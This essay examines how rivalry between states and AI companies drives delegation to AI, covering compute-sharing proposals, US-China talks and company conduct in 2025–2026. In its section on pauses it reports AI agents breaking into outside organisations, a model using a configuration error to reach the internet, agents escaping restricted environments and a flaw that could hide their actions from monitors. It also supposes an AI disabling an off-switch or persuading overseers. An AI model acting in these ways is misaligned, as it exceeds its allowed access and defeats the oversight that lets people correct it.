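In a simple model of a contest between two states, both try hardest when they are equally strong, because a little extra effort is then most likely to change the result. If delegating decisions to AI is part of that effort, they also have the strongest reason to delegate when they are equal. But the model leaves out deterrence and agreements, and equal strength may make agreements easier to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons systems in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missiles. An earlier freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

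### Why equal AI may not be enough

A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on MAIM and argues that equal capability isn't enough. One state may let its AI models run its factories, ministries and army with hardly any review, while another with the same models waits for people to approve what they do, and the first state then gains an advantage.

Suppose the less cautious state's economy grows by 30 per cent a year and the other's by 25. If they start out equal, the first economy will be about 1.5 times as large as the second after ten years and 2.2 times as large after 20. The proposal also describes a military danger: a state could quickly and secretly switch robots from making cars to making weapons. Because neither state can be sure what the other is doing, both have a reason to remove people from decisions. The same pattern appears in Critch's story of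 two cultures, in which one copies the other's ruthless businesses to keep up.

According to the proposal, this competition would favour autocracies, because they can seize computing power and overrule objections more easily. Democracies would have to either fall behind or weaken their own safeguards. As citizens became less useful as workers and soldiers, their governments would also have less reason to restore the safeguards later.

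The argument against relying on parity is convincing up to a point, because a treaty that equalised the number of chips would not determine who makes decisions in the tax office. But a country with half its neighbour's output can often defend itself, especially if it has nuclear weapons. According to the proposal, the United States would probably need more than three to five years after building AGI to gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear state. If so, a careful democracy would have some time to watch its rival's automation and prepare defences without copying all of it.

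### A joint body for computing power

The proposed remedy is an international organisation that would control most of the computing power used for advanced AI. It would house the chips at a few secure sites, where its staff would supervise all AI research above a set amount of computing. That limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. Member states would use the organisation's AI systems for approved purposes, under monitoring, and would share the technologies those systems invented. Quotas would distribute access according to population and need, so the current leaders wouldn't keep most of it.

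If most of the chips were under joint control, no member state could gain much by removing people from decisions faster than the others. States could wait for a parliament or a court without falling far behind. They would still have the other motives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which are cheaper administration and more obedient staff. The organisation might refuse to approve some uses, but a government that wanted an automated police force could say it needed one to fight crime.

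The model for this kind of delegation is the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan in May 1950, and the authority was working by August 1952. It could make quick decisions, but a council of ministers limited its powers and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss its leaders. Setting up a similar authority as quickly may be hard today, because West Germany had lost a war and wanted to regain its standing, whereas the United States and China would be giving up advantages they still hold.

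The danger is that the organisation itself becomes the single power. It would have the best AI and most of the chips, and every member would depend on it. Forethought describes how the first project to build superintelligence might get other countries to do what it wanted without using force, or take control of resources in space and keep everyone else out. A joint body that built superintelligence first would be in the same position.

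The proposal tries to prevent this by giving the members ways to stop the organisation:

- The organisation could use its own advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, and member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms.
- A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off its computers remotely, and a large enough minority could impose a pause in AI development.
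- If all else failed, a state with suitable weapons could destroy the data centres, which would stand in remote places for this reason.

In an organisation with 40 members, any 12 acting together could use the off-switch. This would be a real check in the early years, but once the organisation's AI ran members' hospitals and power grids, they would hurt their own people by using it. Only a few countries have missiles that could reach a distant data centre, so destroying one as a last resort would be an option mainly for states that are already powerful. The organisation's systems might also be good enough at hacking to disable the switch, or persuasive enough to convince 29 members that nothing was wrong, leaving too few to use it.

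Ordinary citizens would have only indirect access to these controls. A voter in Lyon helps elect a government, which helps appoint the leaders who supervise the AI. If her government and the organisation agreed on something she opposed, the off-switch would not help her. Her best protection would be that 40 governments rarely agree on everything.

Carrying out the proposal could also be dangerous. It calls for France, Britain and other European countries to form a coalition and warn that they may act against anyone who develops AI beyond certain limits outside a cooperative framework. Pressure would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and could end with missile strikes, even on an ally's data centres. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. Like the Flash War, the proposal relies on threats and on every government reading them correctly.

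### Whether rivals can agree on limits

Governments may not need a body that powerful if they can agree to hold back. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that former rivals and enemies have formed defensive alliances against an urgent shared threat. MIRI wants an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop the advance of AI until people can build superintelligence safely. Members would track AI chips and check how they are used, limit the computing used to train any model, and ban the most dangerous research. Existing safe uses of AI could continue.

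Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had distrusted one another for two decades, but they cooperated against Germany in the Second World War. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the two democracies sent it trucks, aircraft and food. The alliance broke up soon after the war, once the shared enemy was gone. The threat of superintelligence is also harder to agree on than an invading army, because many people in both governments expect to gain from the technology.

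Arms control gives some hope, mainly where each side could check the other's compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The 1972 convention on biological weapons did not provide for such inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme employing about 40,000 people. Western intelligence learned the programme's true size only from defectors.

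A limit on one kind of weapon can also push competition into another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building cruisers. If states agreed to stop training larger models, they might compete by handing more decisions to the models they already had.

Delegation would be much harder to limit by treaty than computing power. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't easily tell whether a colonel considered an order or merely clicked "approve". A useful treaty might instead require things inspectors could observe, such as a second set of sensors or a minimum delay before a weapon fires. Rivals would accept a delay only if each believed the other would wait too.

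The United States and China have taken a few steps of this kind. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) in The Express Tribune. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

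The incident channel could help in a case like the Flash War if someone in country A could tell country B, before B responded, that a system had malfunctioned. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a channel works only if people have time to use it and are free to act on what they hear, so it would be useless if a weapon retaliated automatically within seconds.

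As announced, the arrangement commits the two governments to talking. The reported terms do not limit how much computing power either may use, let inspectors into data centres or require a person to approve military decisions. They also leave each government free to automate its police and civil service as fast as it likes. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

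## What competition between AI companies has done so far

Governments have set few binding limits on how fast companies may develop AI, so the companies have mostly decided for themselves when to slow down, what to hand over to AI and whom to please. Their record in 2025 and 2026 is a rough test of both claims about rivalry. We cannot observe how a single AI company would have acted in the same period. The best evidence of what rivalry caused is therefore often the reason a company gave at the time, though companies may choose their stated reasons to serve their own interests.

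### A safety promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely, so it changed its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

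The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

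Suppose two companies are level and both follow this policy. Neither has a lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second could hold both to a high standard, but only once each has strong evidence that the other is being careful. Until then both carry on, even if both would rather stop. The promise to delay is therefore weaker the smaller a company's lead, and AI companies have been running a close race.

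People disagree about how much of a commitment the change removed. An insider who had pushed for the change argued in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong".

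Rivalry probably caused this change, though a company that simply wanted to keep earning money could have given the same explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### Pauses after accidents

Companies did stop some of their work later that year, while their rivals were still close behind. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

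On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety work. According to the company's later post *Path to Astra*, it paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

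A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses in an earlier review. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

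Anthropic took similar steps after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The companies paused while competing with each other, though competition did not cause the pauses. This is evidence against a strong form of the delegation claim, in which no company can risk stopping while its rivals keep going. But the pauses were short, and at the present pace a company loses little ground in a short pause. If capability doubles every four months and a company's progress stops for 11 days, a rival gains about 7 per cent on it. A three-month pause would give the rival 68 per cent. If capability doubled twice a month instead, even 11 days would give the rival about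 66 per cent. So a company that can pause today without falling far behind may find it much harder once AI speeds up research.

### Outside evaluators and a pledge to match

Rivals can also push one another towards better behaviour, especially when it requires less sacrifice than a pause. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

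Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company may remove certain details, such as customer data and parts of a model's design.

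On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system and can speak only to certain employees. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first assignment covers a single training run and is narrower than METR proposed.

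Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week, even though Altman had publicly promised much more.

Rivalry had some good effect in this case, because Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI's promise matched Anthropic's more closely than its actual arrangement did, perhaps because few people will compare the access terms. The companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included working with outside auditors, and OpenAI presented its agreements as a way of keeping that commitment, so rivalry wasn't the only cause.

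Anthropic's second commitment requires strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Such evaluators could provide that evidence if they had good access to every leading company, and each company would then have less reason to assume the worst about the others.

### How much work companies have handed over

The companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of their work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post, it used ratings made by its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated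 "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set the research priorities.

All these figures are self-reported, and most of them describe tasks, not decisions such as which experiment to run.

As an outside check on Anthropic, METR worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no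 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

METR warned that these estimates are very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

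A speed-up of this size would give other developers a strong reason to use AI in the same way, because a competitor that stayed at the old pace would fall almost a year further behind each year. But a company without rivals would also want faster and cheaper research, so the figures are consistent with the delegation claim without showing that competition caused the change.

Anthropic's policy defines a highly capable model partly by whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If she is right, whether Anthropic has to delay may depend on how close it thinks its competitors are. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own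 view of where it stood against the policy.

Rivalry has had a clearer effect on what the public can learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Voters who wanted to know how fast AI was improving had to rely on METR's judgement, partly because Anthropic was concerned about helping its competitors.

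### A target to double output

Better evidence on how people lose control of decisions comes from a company that doesn't build frontier AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

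The company reached the target in the tenth month, when each active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. Some of the increase had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, and with other developers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use.

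Reviewers couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total had roughly tripled, about nine times as many changes now got no human review. People still reviewed more changes than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The company had asked for more output and handed over much of the checking to get it. Its reviewers were in a similar position to the official in an earlier section who has to approve 400 welfare decisions in a day.

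This handover did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, which supports Christiano's view that owners may lose little when AI works as intended. But this measure could miss slower harm, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and did not randomise the rollout, so other companies might see smaller gains.

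He and colleagues don't say whether competitors' use of AI prompted the target. Other companies have also pushed their staff to use AI. Shopify made effective use of it a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted the tools. Competition may explain all this, but an executive with no competitors might still want twice as much software from the same staff.

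### Whom the companies court

AI companies do try to win people over, but mostly as customers. In February 2026, as OpenAI was preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude and bought Super Bowl airtime to mock the idea of ads in a chatbot. People who disliked ads gained something from this rivalry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought concentrated power into the dispute over advertising by calling Anthropic authoritarian and accusing it of wanting to control how people use AI.

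In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, hoped for superintelligence that was cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar case in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He said he planned to give everyone a powerful assistant, while others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole.

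Both men promised access to a product, but neither promised a say in how the company runs it. Zuckerberg's statement was also useful to Meta, which needed to give people a reason to choose its assistant over ChatGPT.

The open-weights letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed makes an argument close to Naam's. The signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers for running models. The natural audience for such a letter is officials who might restrict open models and businesses that might adopt them. If the letter succeeds, citizens could benefit from having more suppliers to choose from, but the companies weren't offering citizens anything in return for their support.

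AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, where voters matter more directly. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It supports light national rules for AI, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

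Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. The committee needed voters to defeat Bores, but it offered them nothing on AI and didn't ask what they thought of it. Its real aim was to influence the people who write the rules, including those who might fear becoming its next target.

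AI companies' election spending is a weak form of courting voters. It shows that the companies still care how people vote, because elected officials can regulate them. Companies that favor different policies also fund campaigns on both sides of AI regulation, which a single AI company would have no reason to do. But an ad that changes somebody's vote by talking about immigration gives that person no more influence over AI.

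### The Pentagon and its other suppliers

The US government also buys AI from these companies, and in 2026 Anthropic refused some of its demands. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes the negotiations that followed, based on the company's court petition. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

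In late February 2026 the Department of War threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused to remove the restrictions, but accepted that the department was free to choose contractors who shared its views.

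The Department of War labelled Anthropic a security risk in a letter that the company received on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the label applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Anthropic went to court and has since estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

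Anthropic's rivals took the work. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems. OpenAI accepted a contract to put its models on military networks, as BingX's *Anthropic CEO criticizes Pentagon's "supply chain risk" order blocking military contractors* reported. Altman said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. He asked the department to offer every company the same terms. If the limits are as firm as he said, OpenAI obtained part of what Anthropic wanted by being easier to deal with. Outsiders can't easily judge how firm they are, because that depends on how the department interprets the contract and the law.

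The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation, finding that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.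 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal had less effect because the government had other suppliers. If each supplier has an even chance of refusing a demand and decides independently, a state with one supplier is refused half the time, while a state with four is refused by all of them only one time in 16. Having other suppliers also made it easier for the department to punish Anthropic. If Claude had been the only option, Anthropic's refusal would have been more powerful, but also more likely to provoke the government into taking control. The department might have conceded the two limits, or it might have carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

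Competition also helped Anthropic through customers and engineers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps after the dispute became public, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two limits. Customers could reward Anthropic because they had a choice of AI companies, and engineers who object to an employer's contracts have more influence when a competitor would hire them. The department could still get AI elsewhere, but this support made refusing it less damaging to Anthropic.

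It isn't clear that citizens should want suppliers to win such disputes, since the Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Amodei answers to a company board. But a ban on mass surveillance protects citizens from the officials who are supposed to represent them, and a supplier's refusal is useful mainly when courts and legislators have failed to set that limit. When there are several suppliers, the limit is effective only if it is a law or a term they all insist on.

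### Before people lose their leverage

All of this happened while most people still had jobs and votes. Anthropic and OpenAI need researchers who might resign, customers who might switch and officials who have to win elections. Hundreds of engineers can embarrass their employers with a letter because they would be hard to replace. If AI did the research, the same letter would matter much less. So even if the two companies remain rivals, they may later do less to win public support than the modest amount they did in 2026.

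The evidence on delegation could mislead in the opposite direction. Companies have kept people involved partly because people catch mistakes that AI still makes, and a company that removed its researchers today would probably slow down. Once AI no longer needs their help, keeping them in charge could put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. The record so far can't show how many companies would keep people in charge anyway, because it comes from a period when people were still useful.
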